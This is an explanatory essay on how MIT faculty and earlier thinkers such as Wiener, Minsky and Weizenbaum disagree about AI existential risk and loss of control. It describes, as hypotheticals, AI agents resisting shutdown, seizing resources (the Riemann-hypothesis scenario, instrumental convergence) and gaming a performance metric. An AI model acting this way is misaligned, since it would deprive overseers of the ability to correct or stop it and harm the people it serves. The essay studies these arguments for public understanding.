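# Divergent Views on AI Existential Risk among MIT Faculty

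## Who disagrees at MIT, and about what

MIT professors publicly disagree about whether advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks it does and campaigns against building machines that are smarter than people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attributes such fears to bad forecasting. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor focus mostly on work, wages and who ends up with power.

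On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW printed it in full in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Tegmark signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within days Acemoglu told the Boston broadcaster GBH that talk of extinction "exaggerates the capabilities of the current technologies" and draws attention away from "more mundane damage" such as misinformation, lost jobs and threats to democracy. By then Tegmark was campaigning for a pause in training the most powerful systems. On 22 June, at the *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) in Toronto, he and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat.

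The two men hardly contradict each other about the technology, since a person could consistently believe that the public overrated ChatGPT and that its successors might be deadly. Acemoglu was talking about the systems of 2023, while Tegmark was talking about machines that nobody had built yet. He had compared their arrival to an asteroid strike that April in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023).

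Acemoglu and Tegmark did disagree about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from nearer harms. Acemoglu thought it does. Tegmark had already responded to that charge in his essay. He listed bias, surveillance, job losses, inequality and a dozen other problems, wrote that he wanted more focus on all of them, and added that nobody would keep quiet about an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. His reply works only for readers who already accept that AI poses an extinction risk. It also leaves open whether worrying about one danger leaves the public with less patience for others, a factual question that neither man had settled.

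### The people

Each of the five speaks for himself, and none of them speaks for MIT.

Tegmark is a professor of physics. According to MIT's *Max Tegmark* page, he worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for his first 25 years as a researcher, and he now works mostly on the physics of intelligence, using methods from physics to understand brains and AI systems. He also founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause. His recent safety research, according to the institute's *Max Tegmark* biography, includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what an AI system is computing by examining its internal workings.

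Brooks is an emeritus professor and has no research group or students at MIT, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks* page. He joined MIT in 1984, and from 1997 to 2007 he directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then the laboratory's successor, CSAIL. He also co-founded three robot companies: iRobot (which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner), Rethink Robotics, and Robust AI. A biography for a 2026 event, SNF Nostos' *Rodney Brooks*, describes his blog as an effort to "moderate current hype into realistic expectations". His scepticism follows decades of trying to make machines work outside the laboratory, which is good experience for judging how long products take, but less obviously so for judging software that does no physical work.

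Acemoglu is an Institute Professor, MIT's highest faculty rank, and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Johnson and James Robinson for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. The MIT Stone Center lists his fields as ranging from political economy to technological change and inequality. Johnson teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management and was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund in 2007 and 2008. He has also been an "AI Ambassador" for the British government since December 2025, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Meet the Team* page. Autor is a labour economist who studies how technology and trade affect jobs and pay, according to his MIT Stone Center entry. The three co-direct the centre and published a joint paper, *Building pro-worker AI*, in February 2026. They collaborate closely but make separate arguments, so quoting one of them for all three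 would be a mistake.

The split crosses departmental boundaries. The MIT signers of the extinction statement include the computer scientists Phillip Isola and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pattie Maes of the Media Lab, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the management professor Sinan Aral. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and former colleague of Acemoglu's, also signed. A signature shows only that a person thinks the danger deserves priority, not how likely they think extinction is or what they want governments to do.

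### The terms of the argument

Today's chatbots use large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which training changes to improve the output. Given the words "the capital of France is", a trained LLM assigns a high probability to "Paris". An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, a chatbot can describe the trains to Lyon, while an agent can search the timetable, compare fares and buy a ticket.

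Developers also use reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on a chosen measure. When a program learns a video game, for example, it tries out moves, and the training makes the moves that raised its score more likely. But if a company scores its customer-service agent on how many complaints it closes in an hour, the agent may learn to close complaints without solving them. This is an example of misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing something other than what its makers, users or society want from it. Misalignment does not require malice, and the damage in this example is small.

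Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but writers set the threshold differently. In Tegmark's 2023 essay, AGI can do most intellectual tasks that people can, expressly including AI development, so it could do the work of the engineers who built it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls far short of AGI because it can do nothing else. A system that could learn bookkeeping one week and contract law the next, about as well as a capable person, would come close. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including physics, negotiation and military strategy.

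Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that matter to their future. An example would be a system that copies itself to computers around the world faster than anyone can delete it. Official definitions differ in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so a model that escaped control for just a weekend could meet only the European definition.

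Misalignment and loss of control are different, though writers often treat them as the same thing. The customer-service agent is misaligned, but its owner can switch it off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, through disruption alone. If a wave of faulty agents brought down a country's payment system, its citizens would have less control over their lives even though no AI had taken charge.

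An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid is the standard example. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if everyone survived.

### What AI can do in December 2026

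Remarks about AI become outdated quickly. When Acemoglu spoke to GBH, the strongest publicly available model was OpenAI's GPT-4. The pause letter urged laboratories to stop training anything more powerful, according to a correction in TIME's *Max Tegmark* profile, but they continued. In November 2026, *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's (2026) weekly chronicle of the field, described Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 as a tool for the hardest and most complex tasks. It placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude on one general index of ability and slightly behind on another. Models of this class write software and contribute to scientific and mathematical discoveries, including new proofs. AI is also speeding up research, and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts expect superintelligence as soon as 2027. Zvi thought AI able to do all remote work might or might not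 arrive within a year. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

The same models do some tasks superbly and fail at others that look no harder, a pattern that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School calls the "jagged frontier". In an August interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Acemoglu praised the advances in coding and proofs but said that users still had to do "a lot of detailed babysitting". He saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and noted that employment in customer service had barely moved. He spoke before the autumn's releases, and employment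 figures lag behind the technology in any case. Still, the economy's use of the models in 2026 fell far short of what they could do.

### Four questions in one quarrel

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. Suppose Anna wants to buy a second-hand car and her husband Ben does not. She likes the large boot. He dislikes the colour and suspects that the gearbox is about to fail, while she thinks it is sound. Ben would accept the colour if he trusted the gearbox, and Anna would give up the car, despite its large boot, if the gearbox were failing. So the gearbox is a crux for both of them, while the colour and the boot are not cruxes. Having a mechanic inspect the gearbox will help them more than arguing further. But if Ben's real objection were that the family should not own a car at all, a perfect report on the gearbox would not change his mind.

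In the public quarrel over AI there are at least four places where a crux could sit.

MIT faculty disagree about how capable AI will become, and when. Tegmark wrote in 2023 that superintelligence was nearer than most people's retirement. In a January 2025 review of his own forecasts, summarised by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger, Brooks wrote that AI was not about to replace scientists or end coding as a job. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Tegmark's is about what machines will be able to do and Brooks's is about who will still be employed. Acemoglu's assessment has changed with the technology. In August 2026 he said that you would need to have "your head in the sand" to call AI a stochastic parrot, a dismissive name for a program that strings plausible words together without understanding them.

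People who expect superintelligence by 2030 can still disagree about whether it would escape human control. Tegmark does not expect it to do as it is told. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 interview he described superintelligent AI as a new species, able to copy itself, and asked why people should agree to stop being masters of the Earth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control varies greatly, so neither side can appeal to a consensus.

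People also disagree about which harms come first, but the concerns raised at MIT overlap a good deal. Acemoglu's remarks to GBH and Tegmark's essay both mention misinformation, job losses and threats to democracy. In a Project Syndicate essay that MIT News excerpted, Acemoglu called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced". His main concern was what AI may do to people's ability to learn, share knowledge and find meaning in what they do, and the prospect that machines might one day rule was secondary.

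The fourth disagreement is over what governments should do, and people's views on the other three don't settle it. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent may want a ban because so much is at stake, while someone who puts it at 30 percent may oppose one as unenforceable. About six months after the pause letter, Tegmark still wanted work on stronger models to stop until they could meet agreed safety standards, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. Acemoglu wants to redirect the technology towards tools that extend what workers can do, and he suggested at the launch covered in MIT News' *Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work Launches* that this may take public investment in different kinds of AI. A government could adopt both proposals. Both men also object to the AI companies' current course. Tegmark fears that AGI would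 lead quickly to something nobody can control, and Acemoglu objects that the pursuit of AGI pulls effort away from tools that would make workers more valuable.

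## Wiener, Minsky and Weizenbaum on the dangers of thinking machines

People at MIT were arguing about intelligent machines decades before Tegmark and Acemoglu did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener feared that automation would ruin workers and that fast machines would carry out the wrong instructions before anyone could stop them. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected machines to overtake people and mostly welcomed the prospect. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that people should keep some decisions for themselves however clever computers became.

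### Wiener's warning to the unions

Wiener became famous for *Cybernetics* (1948), a book about control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating on or off. Wiener saw that electronic computers would extend this kind of control to factory jobs that require judgement as well as those that require physical strength.

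Norbert Wiener described union officials as "totally unprepared" for questions about the very existence of labour, because wage disputes and shop stewardship took up their time, in a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. In *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), Wiener began by introducing himself and mentioned his repeated attempts to make contact. He predicted "the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line, and wrote that under existing industrial arrangements the unemployment "can only be disastrous", in lines quoted in Bailey's *Were the Luddites right?* He guessed that the crisis would come within ten to twenty years. He had refused to advise a company interested in such machines, and he offered to back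 Reuther whether the union tried to secure the technology's profits for labour or to suppress the technology.

The New York Times commissioned an essay from Wiener on the same subject that year, asked for repeated rewrites, and did not print it at the time, according to Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*. In an extract reprinted by BeyondTHC, Wiener warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if society adopted the new machines while still valuing people as the factory system then did. He blamed this danger on the people who would own the machines and on how little they valued their workers, and he thought a society with other values could avoid it.

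Wiener brought these arguments to a general audience in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He expected "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He compared the automatic machine to a slave, since anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept a slave's conditions. He also discussed machines that might help govern a country. At that point he was less afraid that such a machine would seize power by itself than that a small group would use it to control everyone else.

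The jobs forecast was partly right. More than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's own union, according to a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*. But the mass unemployment never came, as Bailey points out. Wiener foresaw which jobs would go but said little about those that would replace them. Reuther took a middle course. He was unenthusiastic about the unions' campaign for a 30-hour week, and he bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines. As factory jobs kept disappearing, he turned to federal job training and aid for distressed towns, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020).

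### A machine that nobody can stop in time

Ten years later Wiener was also worried about control. He began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by attacking the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Many people inferred from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

His counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A human opponent soon learns its patterns. A learning program also goes back over past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and uses them in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the man who wrote it. The programmer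 could no longer foresee its tactics, even though he had chosen the factors it used.

The machine's speed makes this dangerous. People may not understand how a machine does a task until long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless, just as a driver may see the wall too late to brake. An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are.

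In his plainest example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is an odd illustration of speed, since six months is plenty of time to close a factory. The owner lacked information, and he had also set the wrong goal, since he wanted profit but programmed the factory to maximize production. The war machine in the same article is a better case. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Commanders would have to use war games instead, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation.

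Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a talisman grants three wishes. A man wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. The father next wishes his son back, and when a ghost knocks at the door he uses the last wish to send it away. His first wish was modest, and the paw granted it exactly as he stated it. He hadn't said that he wanted his son alive, which any human listener would have assumed.

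Wiener therefore concluded that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt once it has started need to make certain beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". This rule applies only when they cannot interrupt the machine, so a careful user can either keep that ability or get the purpose right. The modern argument about superintelligence is largely about whether both safeguards will fail.

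Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves was less convincing. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote, and he recalled clever Greek slaves who must have dominated their Roman masters. But a Greek slave had his own interests before he was enslaved, whereas a machine gets its goals, directly or indirectly, from the people who build it. Wiener needed to explain how a machine would acquire other goals.

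Wiener held two worries that later belonged mostly to different people. His letter to Reuther describes machines that harm workers by doing what their owners want, while his 1960 article describes machines that fail even their owners. A factory's machines could do both, first replacing its workers and then bankrupting its owner. Tegmark now campaigns mainly about machines that escape their owners' control, while Acemoglu, Johnson and Autor write mainly about what owners do with machines that work. Wiener saw no need to choose between these concerns, and in both cases he rejected the idea that it is better to adopt new powers faster.

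### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, published a reply in *Science* in September 1960, under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel allowed that a program might one day change those rules, or the way it changes them, and that one machine might design a better one, but he insisted that a machine could do none of this until somebody had instructed it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who believed a machine could develop a will of its own along the way must believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

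Samuel answered the comparison with slaves well, but his reply is much weaker against the examples of the bottle factory and the war machine. The factory bankrupts its owner without wanting anything, and the war machine doesn't need to want anything to do harm either. Wiener's main argument requires only that a machine pursue its goal by means that nobody foresaw, faster than anyone can correct it. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are where that trouble would start, since a programmer who sets the main goal may never see the smaller ones that follow from it. In 1959 Samuel had reported that his own program could learn to play better than its author after eight or ten hours of practice. If everything that came out of the program was something Samuel had put in, then what he put in must include moves that he could not have thought of himself.

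His reply did have one lasting merit, in that it placed responsibility on people. Someone who talks of a machine's will can forget to ask who set its goal and who profits from it. Samuel did not change his mind about the danger, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

### Minsky's mind-children

Minsky shared none of Samuel's doubts about how capable machines would become. In the 1960s he wrote, in a remark quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, that nobody should expect machines to become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop". He added that the presence of intellectually superior beings would completely change what people do and hope for, whether or not people kept some control. His 1967 prediction that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation was premature. A generation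 later, the best programs still failed outside narrow tasks.

*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an article for *Scientific American*, argues that a typical program represents its knowledge in only one way, such as a set of if-then rules, and gets stuck when that way fails. People hold the same knowledge in several forms and switch between them. Minsky gave the same answer to philosophers who said that machines would always lack some vital ingredient such as consciousness. He thought that the machines of his day lacked dozens or hundreds of ingredients, all of which engineers could in principle supply. He later called words like "consciousness" suitcase words because people pack so many meanings into them, and Brooks has borrowed the term to criticise AI forecasts.

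The rest of the article is far more speculative. Minsky expected people to use nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, to replace their worn-out organs and eventually their brains. Electronic components already switched millions of times faster than brain cells, so the new minds could think a million times faster than people do, and half a minute would seem as long as a year. He called them our "mind-children", a phrase from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and answered the question in his title by saying that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

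This is a judgement about value more than a forecast. Tegmark also expects machines that would amount to a new species, but he sees that as a reason not to build them. Someone who agreed with Minsky could accept every technical step in Tegmark's argument without alarm, if the successors were worth having. But Minsky gave little reason to think they would be. He asked what the mind-children should know and who should decide their attributes, and left both questions open. Parents have some reason to expect a child to care about them, but Minsky gave no reason to expect this of a machine.

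He had written about that gap ten years earlier, in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984). There he looked forward to a time when people would tell computers what they wanted and leave the programming to the machine. He then listed the risks, warning that the more freedom people give a servant in choosing the means, the more likely they are to discover too late that it has misread their goals. Like Wiener, he cited the Monkey's Paw.

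But Minsky also noticed a difficulty that Wiener had passed over. Wiener's rule assumes that there is a purpose we really desire, and that the task is to get it into the machine intact. Minsky thought that people's wishes were mixed and conflicting, and that a person offered three wishes by a genie might sensibly begin by asking what he wants most. Although Minsky was an optimist in 1994, he had already warned that the greatest danger would come when people built goal-seeking programs that made themselves more powerful. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

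### The machine that wanted a proof

The best-known scenario associated with Minsky appears in neither of those texts. In it, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI works out that it needs more computing power, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The AI is not hostile to humanity, but humans live on the raw materials it uses.

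There is little evidence tracing the scenario to Minsky. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains an early printed version, in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, did not mention Minsky when describing it. Two years later, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in the second edition of their standard AI textbook that Minsky "once suggested" it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says more cautiously that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Minsky may well have suggested it in a talk or conversation, since it closely fits his 1984 warning, but without a text or recording, the scenario should be described only as "credited to Minsky".

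Yudkowsky did not find the story very frightening in 2001. He saw two ways it could happen. In the first, the machine pursues the proof only as a step towards serving people, but fails to notice that destroying the solar system would harm them. He thought this unlikely, because a machine able to rebuild the solar system should be clever enough to see the problem, and because smaller mistakes of the same kind would show up in the laboratory first. In the second, the designers make the proof the machine's only goal and, as in the Monkey's Paw, leave out something any human mathematician would take for granted, that somebody has to be alive to read the answer. Yudkowsky thought only extremely reckless designers would do this.

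On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) described running all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, through four separate checks without an error. Other mathematicians confirmed the result with several proof-checkers, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

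Minsky's story suggested that settling the Riemann Hypothesis might take a planet's worth of computers. An AI system has now helped to settle it without them. This tells us less about the danger, because Minsky's imagined machine has a single goal, the power to seize whatever it needs, and nobody to stop it. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts how an expert repeatedly guided Claude over several months. Claude also had no means of taking over the world's industry.

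An earlier failure is more informative than the success, because the scenario begins with a machine that cannot finish its task. In August 2026 Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to settle the hypothesis, and it couldn't. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that it did make progress on a related problem about prime numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up this result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This counts against any claim that a capable system will grab resources whenever it can't solve a problem. But this is one case, involving a system that people had trained to be helpful and were watching.

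The thought experiment is about whether a machine used acceptable means to reach its answer, and the computer check cannot settle that either. Lean verifies only that a theorem follows from its axioms, so it would accept a correct proof even if the machine had worked it out on stolen computers.

### ELIZA and the decisions people should keep

Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that did hardly any thinking. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients by reflecting their own statements back to them. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and split the sentence using a template for that word. It then replaced words such as "my" with "your" and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. When a user typed that she needed some help, ELIZA asked what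 it would mean to her if she got some help. If it found no keyword, it made a neutral remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant, so the script needed no knowledge of the world.

The reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum, who had expected people to see through the program once they knew how it worked. Many either did not or did not care. His secretary had watched him build it for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed to record people's sessions, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists suggested that a computer system could one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

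In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted for the sake of argument that computers might become very capable, but said that this did not settle what people should let them do. He wrote that respect, understanding and love are not technical problems, so a computer should not replace a psychotherapist or a judge, even if it could produce the same words. He argued that a machine's intelligence would always be alien to the people whose lives it affected, because it had not grown up in a family or lived in a human body. He also opposed projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless they met a pressing need. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would let governments listen in on telephone calls on a huge scale.

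Weizenbaum's objection, unlike Wiener's, would still hold if the control problem were solved. Suppose a court's computer understood its purpose perfectly, stopped whenever anyone told it to, and matched the sentences of the best human judges. Wiener's 1960 article gives no reason to reject this computer, but Weizenbaum would reject it because the defendant would be judged by something that could not share the human experience on which a judgement ought to rest.

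John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and started MIT's AI project with Minsky before moving to Stanford, thought this was nonsense. Weizenbaum's book recounts an earlier argument in which McCarthy claimed that judges know nothing we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), called the work "moralistic and incoherent". Weizenbaum's willingness to call some research obscene frightened him most. He argued that the word was so vague that officials could use it to forbid whatever they disliked, and that vehement, vague moralising invites authoritarian abuse.

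McCarthy had found a real weakness in Weizenbaum's argument, which gave examples of decisions that require wisdom but no test that would tell a legislator whether parole or the allocation of hospital beds was among them. Speech recognition shows the difficulty, since it might help a government eavesdrop but also lets people who cannot type write letters. McCarthy's question about judges misses the point, because it concerns what a computer could know, and Weizenbaum had already granted for argument's sake that it might know a great deal. They disagreed about what a judge owes the person being judged. Someone facing prison might reasonably want a human to take responsibility for the sentence, but might just as reasonably prefer the machine if it convicted fewer innocent people.

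## The argument that superintelligence would escape human control

Wiener left the user of a fast machine two safeguards: keep the ability to interrupt it, or make certain beforehand that it has the right goal. Tegmark thinks a superintelligence would defeat both. He has argued this in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), in the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate forum, and in interviews up to October 2026. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

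1. Intelligence consists of processing information and does not depend on biology.
2. Nothing caps intelligence at the human level.
3. A capable system has reason to gain resources and to prevent anyone from stopping it, almost whatever its goal is.
4. Nobody can yet reliably specify the goals of such a system or verify what they are.
5. Building one therefore risks loss of control.

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist and Nobel laureate, made an early version of the argument in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a newspaper article prompted by a Hollywood film. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from performing more advanced computations than human brains do. They also repeated the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 idea that superhuman machines could keep improving their own design. They imagined such machines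 outwitting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that nobody could understand. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

Wiener had worried about both. But the four scientists gave no reason to expect that a machine able to do these things would do them. That reason has to come from the premises about goals.

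### Brains, computers and the human level

In The World's October 2025 interview *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Tegmark called the brain "a biological computer" and said people could clearly build much smarter ones. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who taught at MIT until 2003 and one of Tegmark's best-known opponents, agrees with the first claim, accepting that information processing is enough to explain intelligence. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he treats AI itself as proof that knowledge and reasoning need no soul or special nerve tissue.

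Tegmark's argument does not depend on computers understanding what they do, because a chess program can win without knowing what winning means. Some philosophers object that a computer only rearranges symbols and understands nothing, but this would not refute the argument even if it were true.

The claim that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level is harder to defend. The absence of a physical law against smarter machines shows only that they are possible, not that anyone will build them.

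Pinker also objects to placing mice, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to certain problems. He argues that even a fast thinker has to learn about the world by testing explanations against it, which takes time. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a better microchip for itself but then has to wait for someone to build the factory.

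The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, October 2026). He argues from the observation that each generation of GPT models has been more capable than the last, and says he needs no theory of intelligence beyond that. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without specific training in those skills. He concedes that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level. He also recalls that Pinker said "I doubt it will improve exponentially" in 2023, when chatbots still couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon.

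Alexander's argument is stronger than Naam's, although not knowing where a limit lies doesn't show that it is high. Naam's chip factory example is about speed. If machines took thirty years to overtake people instead of thirty days, people would have more time to prepare, but the machines would still overtake them.

Mathematics provides some evidence. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Alexander also credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Machines could therefore help to achieve more than unaided mathematicians had.

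Claude had an expert's guidance, so the Riemann proof doesn't show what it could have done alone. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check whether a proof is right. These results therefore don't answer Pinker's point about learning from the physical world. A system might surpass every living mathematician and still not be superintelligent because it was bad at running a company or winning a war.

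Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the whole discussion is premature. He was responding to a burst of alarm in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

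In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) answers that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. He thinks that larger LLMs will not be nearly enough and that many key inventions are still missing. The laboratories expect their models to find those inventions by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a warmed-over trope from the 1960s and links to Good's paper, which is also the source of the idea in the 2014 article.

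Good's idea could be right despite its age. AI systems already write software and speed up research, so part of his loop exists. Nobody has shown that each improvement makes the next one easier, and without that the loop could slow down instead of accelerating. Newport is right to ask for technical details, but he gives few to support his own confidence that many necessary inventions are still missing.

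Tegmark's argument is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. If Newport is right, the danger is further off, and there is more time to solve the control problem. The two men differ most over whether people will first work out how to build a superintelligence or how to control it. Tegmark said in Epoch TV's *Can We Prevent AI Superintelligence From Controlling Us?* (2025) that "we're much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it. Like Tegmark, Newport doesn't want the companies to carry on as they are. He expects their race to produce "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he favours outside intervention to stop it.

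### Reasons to resist a shutdown

Pinker's most famous objection is that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. He wrote in Popular Science that fearing clever machines will enslave us makes about as much sense as fearing that jets, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He argues that people combine intelligence with a desire for power because natural selection is competitive. Engineers could instead design a machine like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily cook themselves for people to eat. In 2015, he had already complained that gloomy forecasts project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence (quoted in Shermer, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*). Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same case.

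Tegmark's premise does not require an AI that craves power for its own sake. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to keep its records system running all year. If someone switches the agent off in March, the system may go down in April, so a plan that prevents the shutdown serves the goal better than one that allows it, even if the agent does not value its own existence. More computing power would help too. expanding.mind's *Life 3.0*, an outline of Tegmark's book, lists self-preservation, acquiring resources and breaking free of constraints as useful for any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

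Simple counting shows why a machine might do better by staying on under most goals. A hypothetical machine has four possible futures. In one, somebody switches it off at once. In the other three, it stays on and brings about A, B or C. If its ranking of them were random, shutdown would come first in a quarter of cases, and in the rest the machine would do better by staying on. With 99 futures that require it to stay on, it would do better by staying on in 99 percent of cases.

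But developers deliberately train a system towards particular behaviour, which can include accepting a shutdown. A system can also have reason to gain some resources without having reason to seize everything. An agent buying a train ticket needs a browser and a payment card for a few minutes, and taking over a power station would only delay the purchase. So "almost whatever its goal is" is too strong. The premise is much more plausible for open-ended goals, such as making a company as profitable as possible, and owners may well want to give their machines goals like that.

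Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation also undermines his argument. If intelligence doesn't determine what a machine wants, then making it smarter won't make it kind. A superintelligent shmoo, which would want only to serve people, may be possible, but its builders would have to know how to make one and how to distinguish it from a machine that only seems benevolent.

### Models that learn to please their grader

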